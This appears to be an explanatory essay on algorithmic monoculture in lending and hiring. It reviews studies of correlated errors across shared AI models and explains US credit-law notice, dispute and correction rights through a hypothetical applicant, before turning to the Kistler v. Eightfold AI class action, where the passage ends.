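# Notice and contestation rights against decisions by widely shared AI models

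## How one shared model can turn the same person away everywhere

Notice and contestation rights let people learn that an organisation has decided against them and why, and challenge the decision. In the United States, these rights are most developed in consumer credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and later amendments require lenders to tell people when they refuse them credit based on a credit report, and give those people a way to dispute the report and have it corrected. Similar rights might protect people against AI models that many organisations share.

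A shared model is one model, or one vendor's scoring system, that many separate organisations use to make decisions about people. The vendor is the company that builds or supplies the model. A deployer is an organisation that uses it, such as a lender, an employer or a landlord.

The credit score is the oldest example. FICO sells a formula that turns a person's borrowing record into a three-digit number, which lenders across the country check before they lend. The record comes from credit bureaus, companies that collect information on people's debts and sell reports on them. Two lenders that have never dealt with each other may therefore refuse the same person for the same reason.

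Hiring screeners are newer. Employers buy software that reads résumés, scores recorded interviews or marks online games, and a recruiter may see only the applicants it passes. The market has a few large vendors. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2023 more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from one of them, HireVue.

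A market in which most decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones is a monoculture. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region that grows a single crop. Some writers, such as Hedden and Raghavan (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use it only when one algorithm makes every decision of a certain type, but the looser sense fits real markets better. Monoculture is worrying because it can cause correlated harm, in which the same person or group gets the same wrong result from many deployers because those deployers share a model or data. Philosophers dispute whether monoculture is unjust in itself, partly because, when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever model is used.

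### Ten lenders

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, meaning people who would have repaid. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten refuse a given good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model with the same data and cut-off, they refuse the same people, and one good applicant in ten cannot borrow from any of them.

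Each lender's error rate is 10% in both worlds, so an auditor who examined the lenders one at a time would see no difference between the worlds.

Real lenders fall between these extremes. They buy different scores, set their own cut-offs and add other information, but they draw on the same bureau files. Even separately built models overlap in their errors, because some people are harder for any model to judge. Suppose that a fifth of good applicants have short or unusual credit histories, and that each lender wrongly refuses 40% of them but only 2.5% of everyone else. The overall error rate is still 10%. If the lenders err independently within each group, the chance that all ten wrongly refuse a good applicant is about one in 48,000. That is still rare, but some 200,000 times more likely than if all their errors were independent. These figures are invented, but the proportions are realistic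 for some kinds of software. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) fitted a two-group model of this kind to commercial AI systems. In the best fit, roughly a quarter of cases were two to five times harder than average.

### How much real systems overlap

The earliest measurements come from laboratory experiments. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share that independent errors would produce. A value of 1 means no overlap beyond chance. For the ten lenders with one model, the value is a billion. They then tested whether shared training data raises this value. Using US census records and a thousand German loan contracts, they trained two or three models at a time, each to predict something different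 about a person, such as whether a loan was a good risk and whether it exceeded a certain sum. In one arm, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from a separate sample of the same pool.

Sharing records generally raised the overlap in errors, though it lowered it in some runs, and the models' error rates barely changed. The overlap was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a check that only compares groups can miss people whom every model fails. A second experiment, on foundation models (large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks), had mixed results. With photographs of faces, errors overlapped more among models trained from scratch than among models adapted from a common foundation. The experiments involved no real refusals, and the models in each set were not making the same kind of decision. They support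 the modest claim that sharing components can make errors coincide.

Toups and colleagues then studied commercial systems, using an audit of services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ that covered 2020 to 2022. The services recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces, or the sentiment of written reviews. The audit tested three competing services on each task, using eleven datasets. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows three of these datasets, and its third column is the product of the three error rates.

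| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (spoken commands) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (emotions in faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (sentiment of reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Switching services can help a person whom one service fails, but not a person whom all of them fail. Improvements to the services over time did little for people in that position. When Amazon's service improved on the WAIMAI reviews between 2020 and 2021, it fixed 78 cases that both rivals also got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals got wrong. Across all the improvements that Toups and colleagues examined, only about 10% of the gain came from cases that every rival had failed, although such cases made up 27% of the room for improvement.

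People also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two board-certified dermatologists were right and wrong on the same cases even more often than two AI models were. The calculation above assumes that lenders decide independently, which was never true of human lenders.

The strongest evidence about real decisions comes from a 2026 hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor that has its clients' job applicants play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on the game results of at least fifty current employees, which then marks each applicant as recommended or not. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers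 treat that outcome as a rejection because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed at all four. The average rejection rate alone would predict about 3%, though the researchers' baseline uses the rate for each position. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed at all ten. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so that 4% is about twenty people, but the excess over chance appears at every number of applications. There are probably two reasons for it. Some employers used the same model, since 42 models served more than one company. More often, different models used the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days. One poor session can therefore count against a person at every client they apply to for most of a year.

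For comparison, the researchers looked at an older experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, rejection by every company was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. The comparison is imperfect because the older experiment covered only entry-level jobs and counted calls from employers instead of software recommendations. Still, it suggests that the excess comes from the common vendor rather than from hiring in general.

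The researchers had pymetrics score 939 sampled applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant would have passed at least 52 of them. But an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

### Different vendors, similar errors

Evidence so far suggests the problem will not fade as employers and lenders turn to large language models, even though several companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate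 models, even when different companies had built them. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm picks a language model at random and interviews the top quarter of applicants. With twenty firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants independently at random.

Newer models have not escaped the pattern. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 missed the same problem 17 times out of 330, or 5.2%. Chen had estimated that rate from how often pairs of models fail together, and the estimate came to only 2.3%. Comparing models two at a time can therefore understate how many cases defeat all of them. (Seventeen cases is a small number, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere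 from 3% to 8%.)

Two other measurements use correlation, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, while human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures errors in picking the better of two answers. In that task, leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models from Google alone. A leading model paired with a freely downloadable one had only 0.07. Deployers can therefore still find models that make different errors, but they may have to look beyond the leading ones.

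*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) is the closest test to a job application. It showed ten language models a vacancy and two invented applicants, and had each model choose one to interview. The test covered 76 occupations and varied the name and graduation date on one profile to signal race, sex and age. It used each model before and after post-training, the further training that makes a raw model usable. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. The share of excluded applicants was 5.6% among raw models and 17.3% among post-trained models.

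Most of that rise occurred because post-trained models paid more attention to skills and qualifications, and so converged on the same stronger candidates. But they also became less likely to choose older applicants, and they excluded 20.1% of the older group compared with 14.5% of the younger. These were small, openly available models reading short profiles, so the figures are limited evidence about commercial screeners. They do show that a single rejection rate can combine rejections based on qualifications with rejections linked to age.

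### Three causes of the same refusal

A person whom ten deployers turn away may have met any of three problems, and from the outside they look alike.

A data fault is a wrong decision caused by a false or missing fact about the person. For example, a credit bureau confuses two people with similar names and records one's unpaid loan in the other's file. The model may work exactly as its vendor intended. The harm doesn't require a shared model, because ten lenders with ten different models will make the same mistake if they all buy the same file.

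In a model fault, the facts about the person are correct and the model weighs them wrongly. Kyle Behm's case looks like one. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied online for hourly jobs in 2012, and seven companies rejected him. His father, a lawyer, filed discrimination charges over the companies' personality tests, and the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation, according to ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?*. Hedden and Raghavan, retelling the story from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, add that Behm eventually learned every firm had used the same algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his condition and marked him down. *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, a newspaper report on the case, quotes an example of such tests from RadioShack, which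 had applicants agree or disagree that in the course of a day "I can experience many mood changes." If the allegation was right, Behm could have answered every question truthfully and still failed everywhere, with no record about him that needed correcting.

Finally, the refusals may be correct. Ten lenders may rightly decline someone who cannot repay, and every law firm should decline a would-be lawyer who has not passed the bar exam. These refusals are not a correlated harm, however painful they are. But they raise the measured rate at which people are rejected everywhere, and the pymetrics study cannot separate them out because it had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job.

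Of these cases, credit-style rights could repair only data faults. The rights are notice, which tells people about a refusal and its main reasons; dispute, a formal challenge to an item in a person's record; and propagating correction, the duty to pass a correction on to other organisations that hold or used the wrong information. One successful dispute could in principle undo all ten refusals, because the correction would spread through the same sharing that spread the error. But each step depends on the one before. If notice leads half of the affected people to the error, half of their disputes succeed, and half of the corrections reach the other lenders, the rights undo only an eighth of the harm. Correcting the record does not help with a model fault, since the record was right. A correct refusal needs no repair, though the person may still benefit from knowing the reason, and a dispute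 takes somebody's time and money.

Three positions follow from different readings of this picture. Some people would extend credit-style rights to shared AI models. Others would change the model or the market instead, on the view that individual complaints cannot cure a fault that sits upstream of any one person. A third camp holds that dispute rights cost too much and are easy to abuse. Much of the disagreement turns on four questions of fact, and half a century of credit reporting supplies evidence on them:

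1. Do refusal notices help people find the error? Someone who cannot tell a data fault from a correct refusal does not know what to dispute.
2. Do disputes get errors fixed, or do the companies that hold the records mostly confirm what they already have?
3. Do corrections reach everyone who relied on the error, including lenders that have already said no?
4. Can a challenge reach the model itself? If it cannot, a person in Behm's position gains little from the other rights, however well they work.

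## What credit law requires, from refusal to correction

Two federal statutes govern refusals of consumer credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers the records lenders rely on, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers the lender's own decision. Both are in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal law, and the section numbers below refer to the Code.

### How the law grew

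Computer scientist Steven Bellovin's *Case Study* traces credit bureaus to the mid-nineteenth century, when they mostly collected gossip about the well-to-do, often from servants. In the 1960s, large computers made it practical to keep data on far more people. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*, a guide from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the complaints that reached Congress. Bureaus mistook one person for another. They recorded creditors' lawsuits over unpaid bills, but not how the cases ended. Investigators asked neighbours about a person's drinking and home life, and some invented damaging information. People lost services and opportunities because of files they had no right to see.

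Under the Act that Congress passed in October 1970, a lender that refused someone because of a credit report had to tell them so and "supply the name and address" of the credit bureau that produced the report. The bureau had to look into a disputed item "within a reasonable period of time", and delete it if it was wrong or could no longer be verified. People could ask the bureau to tell past recipients of the report about a deletion. But lenders did not have to give reasons, and the companies that supplied the records had no duty under the Act to correct them.

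The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally banned only discrimination by sex or marital status. The U.S. Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) extended the ban to race, religion, age and other grounds, and added a duty to state reasons, which took effect in March 1977. This duty supports the ban because a lender that must state its reasons will find it harder to act on a forbidden one. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists transparency in lending decisions as one of the purposes of adverse action notices.

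Most of the rules on disputes date from 1996. According to EPIC, Congress acted because errors persisted and people still had trouble getting them corrected. It gave bureaus 30 days to investigate a dispute, restricted when they could put deleted items back in a report, and required lenders to mention the right to dispute in their refusal notices. It also placed duties for the first time on furnishers, which are the lenders, debt collectors and other companies that supply records to the bureaus.

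Further amendments in 2003 gave everyone a free report each year, a quick way to block debts run up by identity thieves, and the right to dispute an item directly with the furnisher. They also created a notice for people who get credit on worse terms than many other customers. A 2010 law added the credit score to the refusal notice and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that now writes most of the detailed rules.

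### The refusal letter

Joan Pruitt, a hypothetical applicant, wants a $14,000 car loan. Some years ago another Joan Pruitt, two states away, stopped paying a store card, and a debt collector now holds the $2,300 debt. The collector mistakenly reported the debt as the applicant's to Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, the three nationwide credit bureaus. The car lender buys a report and a score from one of them, sees an unpaid collection account and turns her down.

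Both Acts call this an adverse action. The term also covers revoking credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms requested. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (15 U.S.C. § 1691(d)), the lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell her its decision. It must also give reasons, and the statement is adequate "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken". The lender can put the reasons in the letter, or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, it has 30 days to answer.

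Regulation B, the detailed rule under that Act, sets out what counts as specific. Dankworth, Gesser and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*, explain that a lender may not simply tell an applicant that she fell short of its internal standards or its qualifying score. The lender does not, however, have to explain how each reason led to the refusal. The CFPB's official interpretation sets no number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

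Lenders usually meet the duty with reason codes, which are short standard phrases. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the regulation's ten sample forms, four of them for refusals and other adverse actions. Pruitt's letter might give "collection action or judgment", one of the phrases on the forms. The lender does not have to name the collector or the amount.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds its own contents. Under § 1681m(a) of the U.S. Code, a lender that relied even partly on a credit report must give Pruitt:

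- the numerical score it used, the range of possible scores, the date of the score and the name of the company that provided it;
- the key factors that lowered the score, normally no more than four;
- the bureau's name, address and telephone number, with a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and is "unable to provide the consumer the specific reasons why" the lender made it;
- notice that she may get a free copy of her report within 60 days and may dispute its "accuracy or completeness".

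She may therefore receive two similar-looking lists, one explaining why the lender refused her and the other why her score was not higher. A lender might refuse an applicant because her income is too low for the loan, while every factor on the score list concerns her borrowing record. Dankworth and colleagues point out that satisfying one Act does not prove that a lender has satisfied the other. Lenders can combine both notices in one letter. When they do, they usually follow the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's deadline, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act sets none.

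If the lender had approved Pruitt at a noticeably worse rate because of her report, § 1681m(h) would require a similar notice, with the score, the bureau's name and the offer of a free copy. If it had refused her because of information from an outside company that was not a bureau, § 1681m(b) would entitle her only to "the nature of the information", and only if she asked in writing within 60 days.

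Employers have to act earlier, giving an applicant a copy of the report and a summary of their rights before rejecting them because of it, as EPIC explains. A bureau that sends an employer damaging public records, such as arrests or unpaid court judgments, must either tell the person when it does so or keep "strict procedures" to ensure the records are complete and up to date (§ 1681k).

### The file and the dispute

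Pruitt asks the bureau for her free copy. The U.S. Code's *Disclosures to consumers* (§ 1681g) entitles her to "all information in the consumer's file at the time of the request", apart from scores, and to its sources. The bureau must also list everyone who obtained a report on her in the past year, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. She finds the $2,300 account and the name of the collector that reported it.

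This copy shows only one bureau's file. She can check the other two for free once every twelve months through a shared website that § 1681j of the U.S. Code requires the nationwide bureaus to provide.

She writes to the bureau that the account is not hers and encloses proof of her identity and past addresses. The bureau receives her letter on 1 April. The rest of the procedure is in § 1681i of the U.S. Code, *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*. The bureau must carry out a "reasonable reinvestigation", free of charge, by 30 April. It gets up to 15 more days if she sends further relevant information by then, unless it has already found the item wrong or impossible to verify. If she had found the error through her free annual report, the bureau would have had 45 days.

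The bureau can end the investigation early if it reasonably decides that the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because she sent too little information to investigate. It must then tell her why, and what else it would need, within five business days. Otherwise it must "review and consider all relevant information" that she submits.

Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must also notify the collector and pass on "all relevant information" it has received from her. In practice, it uses e-OSCAR, a web-based system the bureaus share. The bureau fills in an electronic form that identifies the account and reduces the dispute to one or two codes from a standard list. Pruitt's code means the account does not belong to the consumer. The bureau can add a line of text and images of her documents.

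Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681s-2(b), the collector must now conduct its own investigation, review what the bureau sent and report back before the bureau's deadline. It replies through e-OSCAR, marking the account as accurate, changed or to be deleted.

If the item proves inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify, the bureau must promptly correct or delete it. Pruitt does not have to prove that she never owed the money. The bureau must remove an item that "cannot be verified" even if it might be true, so a consumer should win the dispute if the collector no longer has its paperwork.

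Within five business days of finishing its investigation, the bureau must send her the result and a revised copy of her report. It must also tell her that she can ask how it checked the item and can have past recipients notified. If the collector confirms the debt and the bureau keeps it, she can add a statement to her file. The bureau may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps her write it. Future reports containing the debt must then note that she disputes it and include her statement or a summary.

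Pruitt could instead write to the collector. In the circumstances that the CFPB's regulations specify, the collector must investigate and answer her by the same deadline as a bureau (§ 1681s-2(a)(8)). It can ignore the letter if a credit repair company, which disputes items on people's behalf for a fee, wrote or submitted it.

A faster procedure would apply if the other woman had opened the account in Pruitt's name. Under § 1681c-2, the U.S. Code's *Block of information resulting from identity theft* (2024), the bureau must block the debt within four business days of receiving proof of Pruitt's identity, an identity theft report, and her statement that the transaction was not hers. The bureau may refuse or lift the block if it reasonably decides that Pruitt misrepresented the facts or got goods or money from the transaction.

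### How a correction travels

Suppose the bureau deletes the debt on 30 April. The other two bureaus still list it, and the car lender has already refused the loan. Several separate duties govern whether the correction reaches those bureaus and the lender.

| Who must act | When | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The bureau tells the furnisher that it has changed or deleted the item | After any successful dispute | § 1681i(a)(5)(A)(ii) |
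| The furnisher tells the other nationwide bureaus it supplied | When its investigation of a dispute relayed by a bureau finds the item incomplete or inaccurate | § 1681s-2(b)(1)(D) |
| The furnisher corrects, deletes or permanently blocks the item in its own reporting | In the same case, or when it cannot verify the item | § 1681s-2(b)(1)(E) |
| The furnisher tells every bureau it supplied | When a person disputes the item with the furnisher directly and it proves inaccurate | § 1681s-2(a)(8)(E)(iv) |
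| The furnisher sends the bureau a correction | When it finds an error in its reporting, with or without a dispute | § 1681s-2(a)(2) |
| The bureau tells past recipients | After a deletion, if the person asks and names them | § 1681i(d) |
| The bureau keeps the deleted item out of the file | Unless the furnisher certifies that it is complete and accurate | § 1681i(a)(5)(B) and (C) |
| The bureau tells the furnisher that it is blocking an item | When a person reports identity theft | § 1681c-2(b) |

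**To the other bureaus.** The collector found that it had the wrong woman, so it must report this to the other two bureaus. The law requires the nationwide bureaus to run an automated system for such messages (§ 1681i(a)(5)(D)), and e-OSCAR copies the collector's correction to the other bureaus it reports to. The collector's duty to report covers only bureaus that "compile and maintain files on consumers on a nationwide basis". If the collector also reported the debt to a small regional bureau, Pruitt would do better to dispute it with the collector directly, because the collector would then have to notify every bureau to which it had reported the debt.

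The collector's duty under § 1681s-2(b) to investigate and to contact the other bureaus starts only when a bureau relays a dispute. A bureau that deletes an item within three business days does not have to relay the dispute (§ 1681i(a)(8)). It must still tell the collector about the deletion, but that notice does not trigger the duty. The duty is also harder to apply when the bureau itself mixed up two people's files, because the collector's record about the other Joan Pruitt would then be correct and the collector would have no error of its own to report.

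**To past recipients.** The bureau does not contact past recipients on its own initiative. It must notify "any person specifically designated by the consumer" who received a report containing the item "within two years prior thereto" for employment purposes, or "within six months prior thereto" for any other purpose. Pruitt can name the car lender, which bought her report in March, and a landlord who bought one in January. She cannot name the card company that turned her down the previous August, although it appears on the one-year list of recipients in her file. The bureau may charge for sending her written statement if she asks more than 30 days after getting the results, but § 1681j provides for no charge for sending notice of a deletion.

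Neither Act requires the car lender to do anything with the news. Pruitt would have to apply again.

A furnisher may send a bureau its full list of accounts every month, so a deleted debt can come back with the next batch. The bureau must "maintain reasonable procedures designed to prevent the reappearance" of what it has deleted. If the collector certifies that the debt is accurate, the bureau may restore it, but must tell Pruitt in writing within five business days and name the collector. The rules on identity theft go further and bar a collector from selling a debt or placing it with another collector once it learns through a block that the debt came from identity theft (§ 1681m(f)).

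### The lawsuit

If the bureau confirms the debt without a proper investigation, Pruitt can sue it under § 1681i. She can also sue under § 1681e(b), which requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". For the second claim, she would have to show that the bureau's procedures were unreasonable, because an error alone does not breach that duty.

Suing the collector is harder. The Act lets only federal and state officials enforce the duties in § 1681s-2(a), which include reporting accurately, correcting errors and answering direct disputes. She can sue over the duties in § 1681s-2(b), but those begin only when a bureau relays her dispute to the collector. If she had written only to the collector, she would have no claim against it under this Act.

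The applicant usually can't sue the car lender under § 1681m over its refusal letter. Section 1681m(h)(8) excludes private suits over "any failure by any person to comply with this section", and most courts have read that to cover every notice in § 1681m. She can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the lender gave no reasons or vague ones, § 1691e of the U.S. Code (2020) allows her actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

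Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the damages an applicant can recover depend on fault. The U.S. Code's *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance* (§ 1681o) allows actual damages, such as the extra interest she paid on a worse loan. For a wilful breach, § 1681n allows either actual damages or between $100 and $1,000, plus punitive damages. Under either section, a defendant who loses also pays her legal costs and reasonable lawyer's fees, but a plaintiff who files in bad faith may have to pay the other side's fees. She must sue within two years of discovering the breach and no later than five years after it happened.

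### Who would bear these duties for a shared model

A deployer is in the lender's position. The vendor is most like the credit bureau, because many deployers rely on what it sells them. A data supplier, which provides records about people for the model to score, is like the furnisher.

| Duty in credit law | Who bears it | Nearest counterpart for a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the person about the refusal and the reasons | Lender | Deployer |
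| Show the person their file, its sources and who received it | Bureau | Vendor, if it stores data on the people it scores |
| Follow reasonable procedures for accuracy | Bureau | Vendor, for the data it stores |
| Investigate a dispute | Bureau and furnisher | Vendor, and the data supplier if there is one |
| Tell the other nationwide bureaus about an error | Furnisher | Data supplier, but no defined group of vendors to tell |
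| Notify past recipients when the person asks | Bureau | Vendor, which knows its clients |
| Keep deleted items from returning | Bureau and furnisher | Vendor and data supplier |
| Investigate a dispute about the scoring formula | Nobody | None |
| Reconsider the refusal after a correction | Nobody | None |

AI vendors only partly fit the bureau's role. In lending, the bureau holds the records, while a separate company such as FICO writes the scoring formula. Nearly all the duties in the table concern the records. A bureau that passes on another company's score does not have to process disputes about it, only tell the person how to contact the developer (§ 1681g(f)(5)). Many AI vendors do both jobs. Pymetrics, the hiring vendor, stored applicants' game results and also trained the models that scored them. The bureau's duties would apply to the stored results, but credit law has no equivalent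 duties for the models.

Sometimes there is no furnisher. Applicants produced the data themselves by playing Pymetrics's games. If the screen froze halfway through, no outside company would hold a better record to check the result against. The vendor would have to decide whether to accept the applicant's account and allow another attempt.

The duty to tell the other bureaus works because the law defines a nationwide bureau, and each furnisher knows which ones it supplies. No comparable definition exists for AI vendors. If two hiring vendors bought the same faulty employment record, neither would have to tell the other about a correction.

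Some rejected applicants may also get no notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies only to credit. An employer that rejects someone on a vendor's recommendation owes a notice under § 1681m(a) only if the recommendation counts as a consumer report, which depends on whether the vendor is legally a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's term for a credit bureau. The definition is broad enough to cover companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers to supply reports to others, and EPIC notes that courts have applied it to private investigators and college placement offices. A vendor that compiles profiles of job applicants from outside sources may therefore already owe those applicants the duties of a credit bureau. It is less clear whether a vendor has those duties if it only supplies software that an employer runs on its own applicants' answers.

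## The case for credit-style rights against shared AI models

Some supporters of extending credit law to AI vendors argue that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already covers companies that score people for others. The National Consumer Law Center's *NCLC Comments to CFPB RFI on Data Brokers* (2023), for example, urged the CFPB to adopt a rule interpreting "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" broadly. Other supporters want new rights that would work similarly.

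Law professors have made most of the case for new rights. In *The Scored Society* (2014), a study of the scores that lenders, employers, landlords and insurers use to sort people, Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale criticized credit law for regulating a person's credit history but not how a score is derived from it. They wanted regulators to be able to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and people to have a meaningful chance to challenge a score that misjudges them.

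Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to the system-wide regulation that most American proposals focus on. They draw on due process, the principle that a government must give people notice and a hearing before it takes something important from them. Private employers do not owe applicants due process, but the reasons for it, reducing mistakes and respecting the person affected, also apply when a private score determines who gets work.

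Kaminski and Urban also classify the forms such a right could take. Lawmakers can write precise rules or general standards, and they can regulate only the procedure or also the substance of the decision. Credit law uses both rules and standards. The 30-day limit on disputes is a rule, while the duty to make a "reasonable" investigation is a standard. The Act regulates procedure in detail, but leaves a lender free to refuse someone for a poor reason if the facts are accurate.

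### The argument and its assumptions

Supporters of extending credit-style rights to shared AI models start with the history of the 1970 Act. When Senator William Proxmire introduced the bill, he described a company that kept files on the private lives of 45 million people. During the debate in 1970, Congress heard a warning that computers could reduce a person's character to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine". The concern was a file that its subject never saw but that many people with power over the subject's prospects relied on. Supporters say an AI vendor's profile of a job applicant is that kind of file.

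This assumes that the vendor keeps a file, as pymetrics did with applicants' game results. A vendor that discards each application after its model reads it has no file to show the applicant, though the model could still reject the same person everywhere it is used.

Correcting one error at a shared vendor can help a person with every deployer. *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, arose from this kind of error. Richard and Kristin Zabriskie wanted to refinance their home. Several lenders ran their details through Desktop Underwriter, Fannie Mae's program for predicting whether it will buy a loan. Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. The couple had previously defaulted on a mortgage and sold the home in a short sale, for less than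 they owed. Fannie Mae requires a two-year wait after a short sale and a seven-year wait after a foreclosure. Three of the program's eight reports wrongly listed a foreclosure.

The program showed the foreclosure message when a credit bureau's report contained a certain payment code. Changing that one step could have helped the Zabriskies with all their lenders, and helped other borrowers in the same position.

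A shared vendor is also more likely to notice a fault. Suppose a fault affects 10,000 people and 1% of them dispute it. A single vendor serving them all would receive 100 similar complaints. If they were spread evenly over 100 vendors with the same fault, each vendor would receive one complaint and might take it for a fluke. But someone at the shared vendor has to look for the pattern, and the Act does not expressly require a credit bureau investigating one person's dispute to search for others with the same problem. The repair also has to come in time, since correcting a profile does not reopen a job that somebody else has taken.

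People can't ask for a repair until they know their refusals have a common source. Rejected applicants usually know only the employer's name. Kyle Behm found out only later that one company's test lay behind his rejections. The Senate committee that considered the 1970 Act similarly observed that someone who does not know a report caused a rejection has no opportunity to answer it. If rejection letters had to name the vendor, an applicant with six letters naming the same company would know which company to ask for a file. Lawyers and regulators could also find other people in the same position.

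However, the same vendor's name on several rejection letters is weak evidence of a fault. Two independent models that each rejected 41.8% of applicants, pymetrics's overall rate, would both reject an applicant about 17% of the time. The letters would give an applicant a reason to ask for the file, but they would need to see it to find out whether it contained an error.

Employers pay the vendor, and they rarely learn that its model rejected someone they should have hired. When a position draws thousands of applications, an employer can lose many good applicants and still fill the job. The rejected applicant is harmed but has no contract with the vendor. Liability would give the vendor an incentive to avoid these mistakes by making it pay for some of the harm. A jury awarded the Zabriskies $30,000, and the trial court added about $650,000 in lawyers' fees, though the Ninth Circuit later overturned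 both awards.

The Act fixes damages for wilful breaches at $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class action by one million applicants could claim between $100 million and $1 billion. The National Law Review points out that the plaintiffs also do not have to show that the algorithm was biased. Applicants do have to show discrimination in Mobley v. Workday, a suit against another hiring vendor. That suit is going ahead, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

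This argument assumes that improving accuracy is the vendor's cheapest way to avoid liability. But it may be cheaper to send the required forms without changing the model, or to redesign the product so that the Act no longer applies. The argument's strength therefore depends partly on how courts define a consumer reporting agency.

### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

That definition is at issue in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a class action in a California state court. Jahan Sagafi and other lawyers from Outten & Golden and the nonprofit firm Towards Justice filed it on 20 January 2026. Eightfold sells hiring software to more than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, PayPal, Morgan Stanley and Starbucks. The software gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, and ranks the applicants for a job by score. The plaintiffs allege that employers typically look only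 at people near the top of the list.

They base their description of the scoring on Eightfold's own publications. A language model first compares the applicant's profile with the job description, looking for similar work under different titles. It might match a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company with a data scientist at an insurer. Other models then measure how well the applicant's skills and career path fit the job, how closely past employers resemble the new one, and how likely the applicant is to join such a company. These models also compare the applicant with people who have done the job well. A final model, trained on tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes, combines these measures into the score.

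According to the plaintiffs, the platform also uses information that applicants never put in their applications. They cite Eightfold's privacy policy, which lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow among its sources and allows the company to infer a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. They say Eightfold keeps the data and can use it when the person applies for other jobs. If so, a mistaken inference could follow an applicant from one employer to the next, much as the mistaken debt followed Joan Pruitt from lender to lender.

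Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through links containing "eightfold.ai/careers". Sruti Bhaumik, who has more than ten years' experience in project management, applied to Microsoft in July and December 2025. She received one automated rejection two days after applying. Neither woman got an interview for any job she sought through Eightfold.

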